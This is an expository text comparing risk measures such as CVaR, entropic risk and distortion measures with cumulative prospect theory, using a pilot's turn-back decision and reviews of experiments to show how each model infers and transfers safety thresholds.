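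### Distortion measures and chance constraints

Distortion risk measures change the probabilities and leave the costs alone. For costs that are never negative, the formula is

ρ(Z) = ∫ g(P(Z > z)) dz, with z running from 0 upwards,

where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. In the pilot's case, the chance of a cost above 0 is 10% and the chance of a cost above 10 is 1%, so the formula reduces to 10 · g(0.10) + 90 · g(0.01). With g(u) = u this is the expected cost. With g(u) = u/α, capped at 1, it is CVaR. With g(u) = 1 − (1 − u)², it is the expected cost of the worse of two independent flights, or 3.69 for the pilot. If g is concave, the measure is coherent, and Föllmer and Weber describe such measures as mixtures of CVaRs at different levels. The idea resembles the decision weights of cumulative prospect theory, but without a reference point.

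A chance constraint caps the probability of failure directly. The decision-maker chooses the option that

minimises E[Z] subject to P(failure) ≤ δ.

Continuing has a 1% chance of a crash. With δ = 2%, the constraint allows it, and the pilot continues because the expected cost is 1.9, compared with 3 for turning back. With δ = 0.5%, the pilot turns back, however costly that is. If failure means a cost above some limit c, the constraint is the same as requiring the VaR at level δ to be no more than c, so, like VaR, it does not depend on how bad the failure is. Among options that satisfy the constraint, the decision-maker is risk neutral.

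The table compares the objectives, and shows what happens when the crash is ten times as costly.

| Objective | Crash costs 100 | Crash costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1.90 | 10.9 |
| Mean-variance, β = 0.01 | 2.43 | 60.4 |
| Mean-semideviation, κ = 1 | 3.61 | 20.8 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 2.63 | 540 |
| VaR, α = 5% | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 28 | 208 |
| Worse of two flights | 3.69 | 21.6 |
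| Probability of a crash, to compare with δ | 1% | 1% |

Entropic risk is among the least cautious in the first column and by far the most cautious in the second. An analyst who estimated β from how a pilot handles delays and diversions could be badly wrong if they used it to predict how the pilot treats crashes.

### The worst case over a set of beliefs

Artzner and colleagues also proved a representation theorem, which Singh and colleagues state for a finite number of outcomes. A risk measure is coherent exactly when there is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, the risk envelope, for which

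ρ(Z) = the maximum over q in the envelope of E_q[Z],

where E_q is the expected cost if q gives the probabilities. In other words, the decision-maker considers every distribution in the envelope and prepares for the most expensive one.

The envelope for CVaR contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its original probability. At the 5% level, the distribution in the envelope with the highest expected cost raises the chance of a crash from 1% to 20% and puts the remaining 80% on a diversion. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28, the same as before.

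The number 28 therefore has two possible explanations. The pilot may trust the 1% forecast and care only about the average of the worst 5% of cases, which is risk aversion. Or the pilot may be risk neutral but think the chance of a crash could be as high as 20%, which is ambiguity aversion. Singh and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a single model covers both attitudes and they can estimate the envelope from behaviour. The model is less helpful to an operator who wants to keep the expert's risk aversion but correct the expert's beliefs.

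Ellsberg's rule, which averages a person's best estimate with the worst estimate they consider reasonable, also has this form if costs are measured in utility. For the pilot with a best estimate of 0.5% and a worst of 2%, the highest chance of disaster in the envelope is 1.25%. Föllmer and Weber trace the general connection to work by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who in 1989 relaxed the axioms of expected utility to allow for unknown probabilities and derived the same worst-case formula.

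Convex risk measures, a broader family, don't require positive homogeneity. The decision-maker subtracts a penalty from the expected cost under less plausible distributions. Entropic risk is a convex risk measure whose penalty grows as a distribution moves away from the original. With β = 0.01, the chance of a crash is 2.6% under the distribution that determines the pilot's entropic risk. The expected cost under that distribution is 3.62, and subtracting a penalty of 0.99 gives an entropic risk of 2.63.

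### Rabin's calibration argument

The extreme caution of entropic risk over large stakes is part of a wider problem with expected utility. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin proved that under expected utility with any concave utility of wealth, even slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies absurd risk aversion over large ones. A companion chapter, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), gives numerical cases. For example, a person who, at any level of wealth, would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money.

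A person who turns down the small bet would gain no more utility from winning $110 than they would lose from losing $100, so each dollar gained is worth on average at most 10/11 of each dollar lost. Because utility is concave, the top dollar of the gain is worth at most 10/11 of the bottom dollar of the loss, which is at a wealth level $210 lower. The person would also turn down the bet when $210 richer, so the value of a dollar falls by at least another eleventh with each further $210 of wealth. When the person is $10,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about 1% as much. Even an infinite prize therefore adds only a finite amount of utility, and Rabin's theorem shows that this cannot make up for losing $1,000.

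Exponential utility gives equally strange results. In a case that Rabin takes from Bengt Hansson, a person with this utility function who is indifferent between $7 for certain and an even chance of $21 or nothing would also prefer the $7 to any lottery with less than roughly a 40% chance of winning, whatever the prize. Mean-variance has a similar problem, because anyone whose β is large enough that they reject the bet of $100 against $110 would also reject a bet of $1,000 against any gain.

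Rabin's argument also answers the objection that nobody turns down the small bet at every level of wealth, because it works under a weaker assumption. If a risk-averse person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 only while their lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 they must still turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

Other economists reply that the axioms of expected utility don't require utility to depend on total wealth. If utility depends on income from the bet instead, a person's caution about a $100 loss today doesn't show how they would value the same dollars when richer. This preserves the axioms, but a utility of gains and losses needs a reference point, which is the central idea of prospect theory. Rabin attributes the caution to loss aversion combined with a tendency to judge each risk in isolation.

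In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson discussed a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. Many people would refuse one such bet, but almost everyone would want 100 of them together. The 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money overall. Under expected utility theory, a person who would refuse the single bet across a wide enough range of wealth must also refuse the hundred. Similarly, a pilot who judges each flight separately may seem too cautious to an airline that adds up thousands of flights.

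Rabin's original argument doesn't apply to coherent risk measures, because they are positively homogeneous. Suppose a person gives the loss in an even bet a weight of 53% and the gain 47%. They turn down a bet that loses $100 or gains $110, but they accept a possible loss of $1,000 for any gain above about $1,128. Coherent measures avoid the argument only if people evaluate the bet on its own. Most people already face much larger uncertainty about their income, health and home, and adding a small independent bet barely changes the tail of the combined distribution. A person who minimised the CVaR of everything they faced would usually accept the small bet, so the model would no longer explain why people refuse it. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, concluded that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to non-expected-utility theories in general.

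### Time consistency

When decisions come in sequence, a person who minimises the CVaR of the total cost may make a plan and then abandon it halfway, even if nothing unforeseen has happened.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, give an example in which outcomes are payouts, so higher numbers are better, and CVaR is the average payout in the worst 1% of cases. An investor holds an asset that pays out in the evening. At midday the investor will learn either news A or news B, each with 50% probability.

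| News | Payout | Probability in the morning | Probability after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 48.7% | 97.4% |
| A | $2.50 | 1% | 2% |
| A | $0 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| B | $10 | 49.55% | 99.1% |
| B | $0 | 0.45% | 0.9% |

In the morning, the worst 1% of cases consists of the 0.75% that pay nothing and 0.25% that pay $2.50, and averages 62.5 cents. After news A, it consists of 0.6% that pay nothing and 0.4% that pay $2.50, and averages $1. After news B, it consists of 0.9% that pay nothing and 0.1% that pay $10, and again averages $1.

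Now suppose the asset pays ten cents more in every case, and the investor can swap it at midday for a sure $1. In the morning the asset is worth 72.5 cents to the investor, so the investor plans to swap. At midday it is worth $1.10 whichever news arrives, so the investor keeps it. The investor reverses the plan because the news changes which cases count as the worst 1%. Leaving aside the extra ten cents, the cases that pay nothing never fill the worst 1%. In the morning, $2.50 payouts fill the rest, but after news B they are impossible, so $10 payouts fill it instead.

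A time-consistent risk measure rules this out. In Ruszczyński and Zhang's definition, if two plans cost the same today and one is no riskier than the other from tomorrow onwards, whatever happens today, then it is no riskier today either. Under standard conditions, such a measure must have a nested form,

ρ = Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + ρ₂(Z₃ + …)),

where each ρₜ assesses one step ahead. The decision-maker works backwards, assesses the last stage first, and treats the result as a cost of the stage before. With nested CVaR, the investor's asset is worth $1.10 in the morning too, so the investor plans to keep it and does.

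Nesting can compound caution. Suppose a flight has a 10% chance of meeting bad weather, and bad weather brings a 10% chance of a crash that costs 100. The overall chance of a crash is 1%, so the 5% CVaR of the total cost is 20. With nested 5% CVaR, the worst 5% of cases in bad weather are all crashes, so bad weather counts as a cost of 100. The worst 5% of cases at take-off all involve bad weather, so the whole flight also counts as a cost of 100, as if a crash were certain.

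The risk envelope explains the difference. Artzner and colleagues show that assessing the total directly and working backwards agree when the envelope is "stable by pasting", meaning that combining the early probabilities from one distribution in the envelope with the later ones from others always gives a distribution that is also in the envelope. CVaR's envelope lacks this property. The nested calculation multiplies the chance of bad weather by 10 and then the chance of a crash by 10, which raises the probability of both a hundredfold, whereas the 5% CVaR of the total cost allows at most a twentyfold increase.

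Entropic risk doesn't have this problem, because nesting it with the same β gives the entropic risk of the total cost. An analyst who wants a time-consistent model of a pilot can therefore use entropic risk and accept its extreme caution over large stakes, or use nested CVaR, whose α no longer refers to the worst fraction of whole flights. But assuming consistency can mislead the analyst if the pilot is inconsistent. A pilot who minimises the CVaR of the whole flight might set off intending to turn back at a certain ridge and then fly past it, and an analyst who assumes consistency would look for a change in the weather or in the pilot's beliefs to explain the change of plan.

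## Where the two models predict different choices

A pilot who turns back because of a 1% chance of a crash could be following cumulative prospect theory (CPT) or minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR), because both models give a rare disaster more weight than its probability. An analyst can distinguish the two models only by using choices for which they predict different actions.

### How far the models overlap

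Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on training algorithms to maximise CPT value, show that every distortion risk measure is a special case of CPT. The connection is easiest to see when every outcome is a loss, the value function is a straight line and λ is 1. If Z is the size of the loss, the CPT value is then minus

∫ w⁻(P(Z > z)) dz, with z running from 0 upwards,

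which is the formula for a distortion measure with w⁻ as its g. Setting w⁻(p) to p/α, capped at 1, gives CVaR. A w⁻ that jumps from 0 to 1 when p reaches α gives VaR.

When some outcomes are gains, the two weighting functions must also satisfy

w⁺(p) = 1 − w⁻(1 − p).

Under a risk-sensitive objective such as CVaR, an outcome has the same weight whether it counts as a gain or a loss, and the weights add up to 100%. Under 5% CVaR, for example, a 1% chance of a crash gets a weight of 20% and the 99% chance of getting home gets 80%. With the 1992 estimates for prospect theory, the crash gets 4% and getting home gets 91%.

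Lepel and Barakat's result covers CPT with any weighting functions. But the version researchers usually fit to people's choices, which uses the 1992 functions, cannot reproduce CVaR at any level below 100%. The table shows how much the two differ.

| Probability of disaster | CPT weight | α that gives the same weight | Weight under CVaR with α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | none | 100% |
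| 10% | 17.0% | 0.59 | 40% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 0.25 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 0.12 | 0.4% |

The 1992 function multiplies the probability of disaster by 1.7 at 10%, by 4 at 1% and by more than 8 at 0.1%. CVaR multiplies every probability by the same factor, 1/α, until the weight reaches 100%. If a person follows CPT, the α estimated from their choices therefore falls as the disaster becomes rarer, which makes them look more cautious. An analyst who estimated α at 0.59 from choices about 10% dangers would predict a weight of 0.17% for a 0.1% danger, a fifth of the weight the person gives it. If the estimate came from 0.1% dangers, α would be 0.12, and the analyst would predict a weight of 84% for a 10% danger that the person weights at 17%. Above about 38%, the CPT weight is lower than the probability, which no value of α can match.

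These figures compare only the weights. The curved value function also makes large losses count less than proportionally, which offsets some of the caution. An analyst who instead matched the sure loss that the person finds as bad as the gamble would infer an α of about 0.75, 0.39 and 0.23 in the bottom three rows. The figures also depend on the shape of w⁻ below 5%, where Tversky and Kahneman did not claim a good fit. With Prelec's function and an η of 0.685, which matches w⁻ at 10%, the α that gives the same weight falls from 0.59 to 0.04 across the same three rows.

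The mismatch comes from the straight line in CVaR's weighting function. A distortion measure that used the 1992 loss weighting function as its g would match every row of the table, but it would not be coherent because that function is not concave.

### Four tests

Four changes to a choice problem can lead the models to predict different choices. The table gives the predictions of CVaR, entropic risk with a positive β, and CPT with the standard functions and a single exponent.

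| Change | CVaR | Entropic risk | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount to every outcome | Same choice | Same choice | Choice can reverse |
| Turn gains into losses | Cautious about both | Cautious about both | Attitude reverses |
| Multiply every outcome by ten | Same choice | More cautious | Same choice |
| Make the bad outcome likely | Still cautious | Still cautious | Risk-seeking if every outcome is a loss |

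**Adding a constant.** CVaR and entropic risk are translation invariant, so adding the same amount to every option leaves their ranking unchanged. Under CPT, the added amount can push outcomes across the reference point and change the ranking. For example, suppose someone can take or refuse an even chance of losing $40 or winning $60. If the reference point stays at $0, adding $50 to both options turns the possible loss into a $10 gain.

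| Amount added | If they refuse | If they bet | CPT choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$40 | $40 | $0 or $100 | Refuse |
| None | $0 | −$40 or $60 | Refuse |
| −$60 | −$60 | −$100 or $0 | Bet |

Someone who minimises CVaR bets in all three rows if α is above about 83%, and refuses in all three if it is lower.

The cleanest version of this test keeps the final outcomes the same and changes only the description, because a real change in wealth could also change an expected-utility maximiser's choice. Kahneman and Tversky ran this version with their imaginary bonuses. The majority choice reversed, which no risk measure applied to the final outcomes can explain.

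Under CVaR, the risk of a gamble is never lower than its expected cost, whether the outcomes are gains or losses. With α at 50%, a 95% chance of winning $100 is worth $90, and a 95% chance of losing $100 is as bad as losing $100 for certain, so both valuations are cautious. Under CPT, the same gambles are worth $77 and −$83, which is cautious for the gain but risk-seeking for the loss. The fourfold pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found in students therefore counts against CVaR and the other coherent measures in common use.

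A distortion measure can produce the whole fourfold pattern without a reference point, so the pattern does not show that people use one. With the 1992 loss weighting function as its g, a linear value function and no loss aversion, a distortion measure values a 5% and a 95% chance of winning $100 at $15 and $89, and the same chances of losing $100 at −$11 and −$85. The students' median answers were $14, $78, −$8 and −$84. The pattern arises because turning gains into losses reverses the ranking of the outcomes, which moves the large outcome from the best end of the distribution to the worst. To separate CPT from this kind of distortion measure, an analyst needs to add a constant to every outcome or use bets that mix gains and losses.

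**Scaling the stakes.** CVaR is positively homogeneous, so multiplying every outcome by ten changes no choices. Standard CPT choices also stay the same, because the power function multiplies every value by the same factor (10^0.88, or about 7.6). If the exponents for gains and losses differ, CPT choices can change with the stakes when a bet mixes the two. Under entropic risk and mean-variance, decision-makers become more cautious as the stakes grow. With β at 0.005, a mean-variance decision-maker accepts the bet of $40 against $60 but refuses one of $400 against $600. This test therefore does little to distinguish CPT from CVaR, but it can rule out both.

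Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010), in *Rationality on the rise*, tested how risk aversion changes with the size of the stakes, using real money in Beijing. They asked 153 students to value 28 lotteries over gains and the same 28 lotteries over losses. Outcomes ranged from 4 to 55 yuan in the low-stake lotteries and from 65 to 950 yuan in the high-stake ones. The average student had about 700 yuan a month to spend. For gains, the students were significantly more risk averse at high stakes. The estimated value function barely changed, and nearly all the extra caution came from lower weights on the chance of winning the larger prize. For losses, risk aversion did not change consistently with the stakes.

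Neither CVaR nor CPT with fixed weights explains the result for gains. Entropic risk does, but it also implies growing caution over losses, which Fehr-Duda and colleagues did not find. Their test of losses was weaker than their test of gains, because they gave the students money in advance to cover any losses. The students did not risk their own savings or their safety.

The two models can predict different choices when a loss is likely. Suppose someone can pay $80 for certain or face a 90% chance of losing $100. Under CPT, the gamble is as bad as a sure loss of $75, so the person gambles. Under CVaR, it is at least as bad as losing $90 at every α, so the person pays. Choosing the gamble therefore rules out the whole CVaR family, with no need to estimate α. Nearly everyone gambled when Kahneman and Tversky posed a similar choice.

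Making β negative lets entropic risk explain risk-seeking choices, but it also predicts that the same person would refuse to pay even the expected loss to avoid an unlikely disaster. People commonly pay more than that for insurance.

This test works only if the safe option is also a loss. If turning back is the pilot's reference point and a crash is very likely, both CPT and CVaR imply that the pilot turns back.

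### Choosing at random

Another difference, which Lepel and Barakat point out, is that someone who maximises CPT value may do best by choosing at random. Suppose one ticket offers an even chance of $20 and another a 5% chance of $90. With the 1992 estimates, the first is worth $7.48 and the second $8.98, but tossing a coin to decide between them is worth $10.29. Compared with taking the second ticket, the toss halves the chance of winning $90, from 5% to 2.5%, but reduces the weight on that prize only from 13% to 9%, and it adds a 25% chance of $20.

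Someone who minimises CVaR never strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to the better of the two. CVaR is the minimum over η of an expected cost. For any single η, the toss's expected cost is the average of the two options' expected costs. Choosing η separately for each option can only lower that average, so the toss's CVaR is never lower than the better option's. A similar argument covers expected utility, entropic risk and mean-variance.

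In Lepel and Barakat's example, the weighting function strongly favours the best 10% of outcomes, and the optimal policy takes one of two actions 80% of the time and the other 20%. An expert with preferences like these could continue on some days and turn back on others in identical conditions without making a mistake. In a flight log, this would be hard to distinguish from error or from an unrecorded difference in conditions.

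### Experiments with expected value as the rival

Many studies that support CPT compare it only with expected value. For example, *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compares CPT with a "noisily rational" model as a way for robots to predict what people will do when outcomes are uncertain. The noisily rational model assumes that people choose an option more often the higher its expected reward, but sometimes choose a worse one.

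In one experiment, 30 people recruited online imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Stopping meant returning the car late and paying a fine, while accelerating risked a $500 ticket if the light turned red. Kwon and colleagues set the chance of a red light at 5% or 95%, varied how much people knew about that chance, and allowed only eight seconds to decide in half the questions. Most people stopped in every condition, even when the chance of a red light was 5% and accelerating had the better expected reward.

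Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the gap between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing each option, so lower is better. CPT scored −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. CPT's whole advantage came from the 5% condition, and at 95% the two models were about equally accurate. In a check with options whose expected rewards were far apart, people chose the better one 93% of the time.

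The other task was stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, which happened 20% of the time. The unstable tower was therefore worth 21 points on average, one more than the stable tower. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower, and laboratory participants chose it in 75% of trials. CPT scored −8.7 on the online answers and the noisily rational model scored −1.3. In the laboratory, ten people finished their towers faster with a robot that used CPT, because it was less likely to reach for the cup they wanted.

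These results are good evidence against expected value, but CVaR could explain them too. Someone who minimises CVaR at any level below about 99% would also build the stable tower, and with a low enough α would stop at the yellow light. CPT also had an advantage in the scoring because it can always fit the same data at least as well as the noisily rational model, which is the special case of CPT where the exponents, λ and the weighting parameters all equal 1. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters could lead a robot to overfit when it has little data. Their tower results show that a robot can work better with a model that allows for risk aversion, but CVaR might have worked just as well.

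### An experiment with CVaR as the rival

In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested people's choices against expected risk, CVaR and CPT. They asked 82 people from a university to imagine collecting groceries for a delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. Three paths led to the milk. The slowest took 20 minutes and passed the fewest sick people, the fastest took 5 minutes and passed the most, and the third took 10 minutes. Participants saw how many sick people were on each path, how ill they were and how likely they were to cough. They then picked their favourite and least favourite path in each of nine trials.

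Suresh and colleagues coded the safest path as 0, the middle one as 0.5 and the riskiest as 1, then measured how far people's choices were from each model's prediction. The average gap was about 0.4 for expected risk, 0.3 for CVaR and 0.2 for CPT. They concluded that CPT captured people's decisions best.

But the scoring method guaranteed that CPT would do at least as well as CVaR. Suresh and colleagues calculated three gaps for each participant: one from expected behaviour, one from CVaR's risk-averse predictions and one from "risk-insensitive" predictions generated with CPT. CVaR's final score was the smaller of the first two gaps, and CPT's was the smallest of all three. The researchers justified this by saying that CPT can represent the other two attitudes. That is true if CPT's weighting functions are unrestricted, but scoring the models this way measures their flexibility. When each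 set of predictions was scored separately, the risk-averse and risk-insensitive predictions were both off by about 0.3.

Participants in the study differed widely, and none followed expected risk in all nine trials. Their answers to a questionnaire about willingness to take risks were almost unrelated to the paths they chose. But they were aged 21 to 32, most studied or worked in engineering, and none faced a real risk of infection.

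A fairer comparison would fit CPT and CVaR separately to some of each person's choices and test how well each predicts the rest. The choices would need to include both unlikely and likely losses, because the implied α changes most between them. Some problems would also need to describe the same final outcomes from two reference points. The comparison should also include a distortion measure with an S-shaped g. If that measure predicted choices as well as CPT, CPT's assumptions about reference points and loss aversion would not have improved the predictions.

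*Deep CPT-RL* (2021) also compares the objectives, using simulated robots trained to move through a crowd by maximising expected reward, CPT value or CVaR. With suitable settings, the robots that maximised CPT value had fewer bad outcomes than those that maximised expected reward, and their best outcomes were only slightly worse. This result is a reason to consider CPT when designing a robot, but it provides no evidence about how people decide.

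### Movement tasks

The odds in dangerous work often depend partly on the worker's own skill. In movement experiments, the probabilities come from the person's hand movements or from a moving object rather than a printed description, so these experiments resemble flying or surgery more closely than lotteries do.

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, had six people steer a virtual ball towards the centre of a line while random forces pushed it off course. They lost points for steering and for missing the centre, with penalties that grew as the square of the steering force and of the distance from the centre. Under these rules, larger random forces raise the average penalty but don't change how strongly someone minimising that average should correct a given error. Someone who also dislikes variable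 penalties should correct more strongly when the random forces are larger.

Five of the six people did so when the penalty for steering was low, and four when it was high. Estimates of risk attitude were consistent across the two conditions for five of the six. The experiment compared the risk-sensitive model only with a risk-neutral one, as did the driving-simulator study by Singh and colleagues, so it provides no evidence about CPT. Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration*, reached a similar conclusion with people who had to infer a target's position from unclear feedback. The more uncertain people were, the more their responses shifted towards those with the lowest penalty, which a risk-neutral model does not predict.

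The most informative comparison is in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2011), which tested a risk-sensitive objective directly against prospect theory. Participants held the handle of a robot arm and chose between a fixed effort and a gamble. To gamble, they tried to hit a small target in 0.3 seconds. A hit meant pushing against a weaker force than the fixed one, and a miss meant a stronger one. The experimenters first measured how accurately each person moved, so they could set the chance of a hit by changing the size of the target. They then held the variance of the gamble at one of five levels and looked for the average effort at which the person was indifferent between the two options.

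For 11 of the 14 people analysed, the indifference point changed significantly with the variance. Nine were risk-seeking and accepted more effort on average in return for a gamble, two were risk-averse, and three could not be distinguished from risk-neutral. Nagengast and colleagues then fitted three models to every choice and compared them on AIC and BIC, where lower scores are better. Both scores improve with a closer fit and include a penalty for extra parameters, which is larger in BIC.

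| Model | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 6,163.2 | 6,256.1 |
| Risk-sensitive | 5,970.6 | 6,156.2 |
| Prospect theory | 6,015.4 | 6,293.9 |

Nagengast and colleagues treat the risk-sensitive model as a form of mean-variance, but its formula is entropic risk with a β that can be negative. The risk-sensitive model beat prospect theory on both scores, partly because prospect theory was penalized for having one more parameter per person. Without the penalties, the risk-sensitive model still fitted the choices slightly better.

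The result is strong evidence against one version of prospect theory. Nagengast and colleagues set the reference point at zero effort, which made every outcome a loss, so loss aversion could play no role. Participants could instead have treated the fixed effort as normal, so that hitting the target felt like a gain and missing it felt like a loss. The experiment did not test that version. The result doesn't support CVaR either, because most participants preferred more variance, and CVaR cannot represent that preference.

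The fitted weighting function also had the opposite shape from the standard one, with most people underweighting small probabilities. Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, had found the same pattern when they gave people ordinary lotteries and mathematically equivalent pointing tasks. People took more risks in the pointing tasks, where they underweighted small chances of hitting a target and overweighted large ones. Their value function for money was about the same in both. In the lottery part of one experiment, they used 120 pairs of gambles with prizes between $30 and $150 and probabilities between 20% and 96%, so the findings do not cover rare disasters.

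Wu and colleagues tested expected utility, and their participants violated it as people do in the Allais choices. They did not test a risk measure against CPT. But their results undermine any plan to measure an expert's weighting function with lotteries and then apply it to the expert's work, because a person may overweight a 5% chance in a lottery and underweight it when the outcome depends on their own performance.

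Nagengast and colleagues suggest that people were mostly cautious with the ball and mostly bold with the target because they may be overconfident about what they control. The uncertainty about the ball came from outside, while the uncertainty about the target came from the participant's own movements. If this explanation is right, the difference comes more from beliefs than from risk attitudes. A pilot could then seem cautious about cloud and bold about a difficult landing while having the same attitude to risk in both.

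### Different people, different models

A single model may also be wrong because people differ in kind. Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010), in *Risk and Rationality*, analysed two experiments in Switzerland and one in China, all with many choices over real gains and losses. They used a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population contains a few types of decision-maker. The model estimates each type's size and parameters, and the probability that each person belongs to it.

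They found two main types of people in all three experiments. Roughly 80% weighted probabilities non-linearly, and the other 20% essentially maximised expected value. The model assigned individuals to one type with probabilities close to 1, which left few people in between. In the Beijing study by Fehr-Duda and colleagues, the split was about 73% to 27%, and only the larger group became more cautious at high stakes. The two papers share three authors and may share data, so the second estimate is not an independent confirmation of the first.

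Some of the 80% may not follow CPT in every respect. Someone who minimised CVaR would also weight probabilities non-linearly, and a mixture model with no CVaR type would probably place that person in the same group. The studies do show that the choices of a substantial minority can be described without either model, at least for moderate sums of money with stated probabilities.

One set of parameters can misdescribe a group of experts who weight probabilities differently. Suppose 80% of a group have the 1992 prospect theory weights and 20% are expected-value maximisers. For a 10% chance of disaster, the majority give it a weight of 17% and the minority 10%. The average weight is 15.6%, which corresponds to an α of 0.64. An analyst who fitted only this average would predict too little caution from the majority and too much from the minority.

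## What each model implies about a safety threshold

Suppose many observed flights show that a pilot continues when the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 1,000 and turns back when it is higher. An operator wants to use this record to set limits for other flights. Even if the pilot estimates the danger accurately, the limits depend on which model the operator uses to interpret the record.

### Inferring how bad the disaster is

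At the threshold, continuing and turning back are equally good. If getting home is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0, the only unknown is L, the size of the disaster.

Under expected value, 0.999 × 1 = 0.001 × L, so the disaster is 999 times as bad as getting home is good.

Under CVaR with α = 0.1, only the worst 10% of flights count. They consist of the 0.1% that end in disaster and another 9.9% that get home. Getting home is a cost of −1, so

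(0.001 × L − 0.099 × 1) / 0.1 = 0,

which gives L = 99.

Under cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with the 1992 parameters, and with turning back as the reference point, the pilot is indifferent when

w⁺(0.999) × 1^0.88 = 2.25 × w⁻(0.001) × L^0.88.

The weighting functions give w⁺(0.999) = 0.9766 and w⁻(0.001) = 0.008416, so L^0.88 = 0.9766 / (2.25 × 0.008416) = 51.6, and L = 51.6^(1/0.88), or about 88.

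The CVaR and CPT figures are close only because α happens to be 0.1. With α = 0.05, CVaR would give 49. At α = 0.1, CVaR multiplies the chance of disaster by 10, whereas CPT multiplies it by 8.4 and the loss by 2.25. CPT's curved value function then offsets some of that added caution.

### Carrying the threshold to another task

The operator now wants a limit for a flight on which the disaster would be ten times as bad and the benefit the same. Under any of the models, an analyst multiplies the inferred L by ten and solves for p again. Expected value gives 1 / (1 + 9,990), or 1 in 9,991. CVaR gives 0.1 / (1 + 990), or 1 in 9,910. CPT gives about 1 in 18,600.

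| | Expected value | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CPT, 1992 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred L, with b = 1 | 999 | 99 | 88 |
| Threshold if the disaster is a tenth as bad | 1 in 101 | 1 in 109 | 1 in 57 |
| Threshold if the disaster is ten times as bad | 1 in 9,991 | 1 in 9,910 | 1 in 18,600 |
| Threshold if turning back counts as a loss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 297 |

Expected value and CVaR nearly agree because both weight a small chance of disaster in proportion to its probability. If the disaster becomes ten times as bad, its probability must fall about tenfold for the risk to stay acceptable. The coherence axioms don't guarantee this scaling, because positive homogeneity applies only when the benefit and the disaster grow together.

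In CPT, the exponent of 0.88 means that a tenfold disaster feels only 7.6 times as bad, so the decision weight has to fall by roughly that factor. But under the 1992 weighting function, the weight falls much more slowly than the probability near zero, behaving like p^0.69 for tiny p, so the probability has to fall nearly nineteenfold. The curved value function raises the new threshold, and the weighting function lowers it. The value function alone would put it at about 1 in 7,600, and the weighting function alone at about 1 in 28,000. Loss aversion doesn't affect the transfer, because a larger λ lowers the inferred L, and applying the same λ to the new task cancels this effect exactly.

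If the pilot follows CPT and the operator assumes expected value, the operator's limit for the worse disaster will be almost twice as loose as the one the pilot would choose. For a milder disaster, the operator's limit will be stricter than the pilot's, and the operator will ground flights that the pilot would make.

At such small probabilities, the CPT figure depends heavily on the choice of weighting function. If the analyst uses Prelec's function for the loss, again with an η of 0.685, the inferred L drops from 88 to 28, and the threshold for the tenfold disaster becomes about 1 in 400,000. Data on ordinary gambles therefore can't support a CPT limit for a disaster much rarer and worse than those in the record.

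### When turning back counts as a loss

Now suppose the pilot sets out on the original trip taking it for granted that tonight will end at home. Relative to that reference point, turning back is a loss of 1, a completed flight is worth 0, and the disaster is a loss of 88 + 1 = 89. The pilot is indifferent when

2.25 × 1^0.88 = 2.25 × w⁻(p) × 89^0.88.

The loss-aversion coefficient, λ = 2.25, appears on both sides and cancels. The decision weight at the threshold is then about 0.019, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 297. The pilot now accepts more than three times the danger, although neither the harm from a crash nor the value of the trip has changed. Nearly all of the change comes from loss aversion, since setting λ to 1 and leaving the reference point at turning back would give a threshold of 1 in 314.

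For expected value and CVaR, the new reference point subtracts 1 from every outcome, which doesn't change the threshold because both measures are translation invariant. Under CVaR, turning back now counts as a loss of 1, and continuing counts as a loss of (0.001 × 100) / 0.1, which is also 1, so the threshold remains 1 in 1,000.

The reference point also affects the original inference. If the pilot already saw turning back as a loss when the observer recorded the threshold of 1 in 1,000, the CPT estimate of L is 227 instead of 88. If a diversion were part of the plan from the start, the same pilot would lower the threshold to about 1 in 3,300. An operator who accepts CPT could therefore make pilots more cautious by having them plan for a diversion, while one who accepts CVaR would see no reason to do so.

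### A limit instead of a trade-off

The pilot may have resolved never to accept a risk above 1 in 1,000, however much the trip is worth. A pilot who followed that rule would leave the same record as one who weighed the trip's value against the danger.

In 1952, the economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule of this kind, known as safety first, in which investors pick the portfolio with the lowest probability of a disastrous return. The journal note *Comment* (2009) contrasts this aim of economic survival with the expected-utility objective of Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory.

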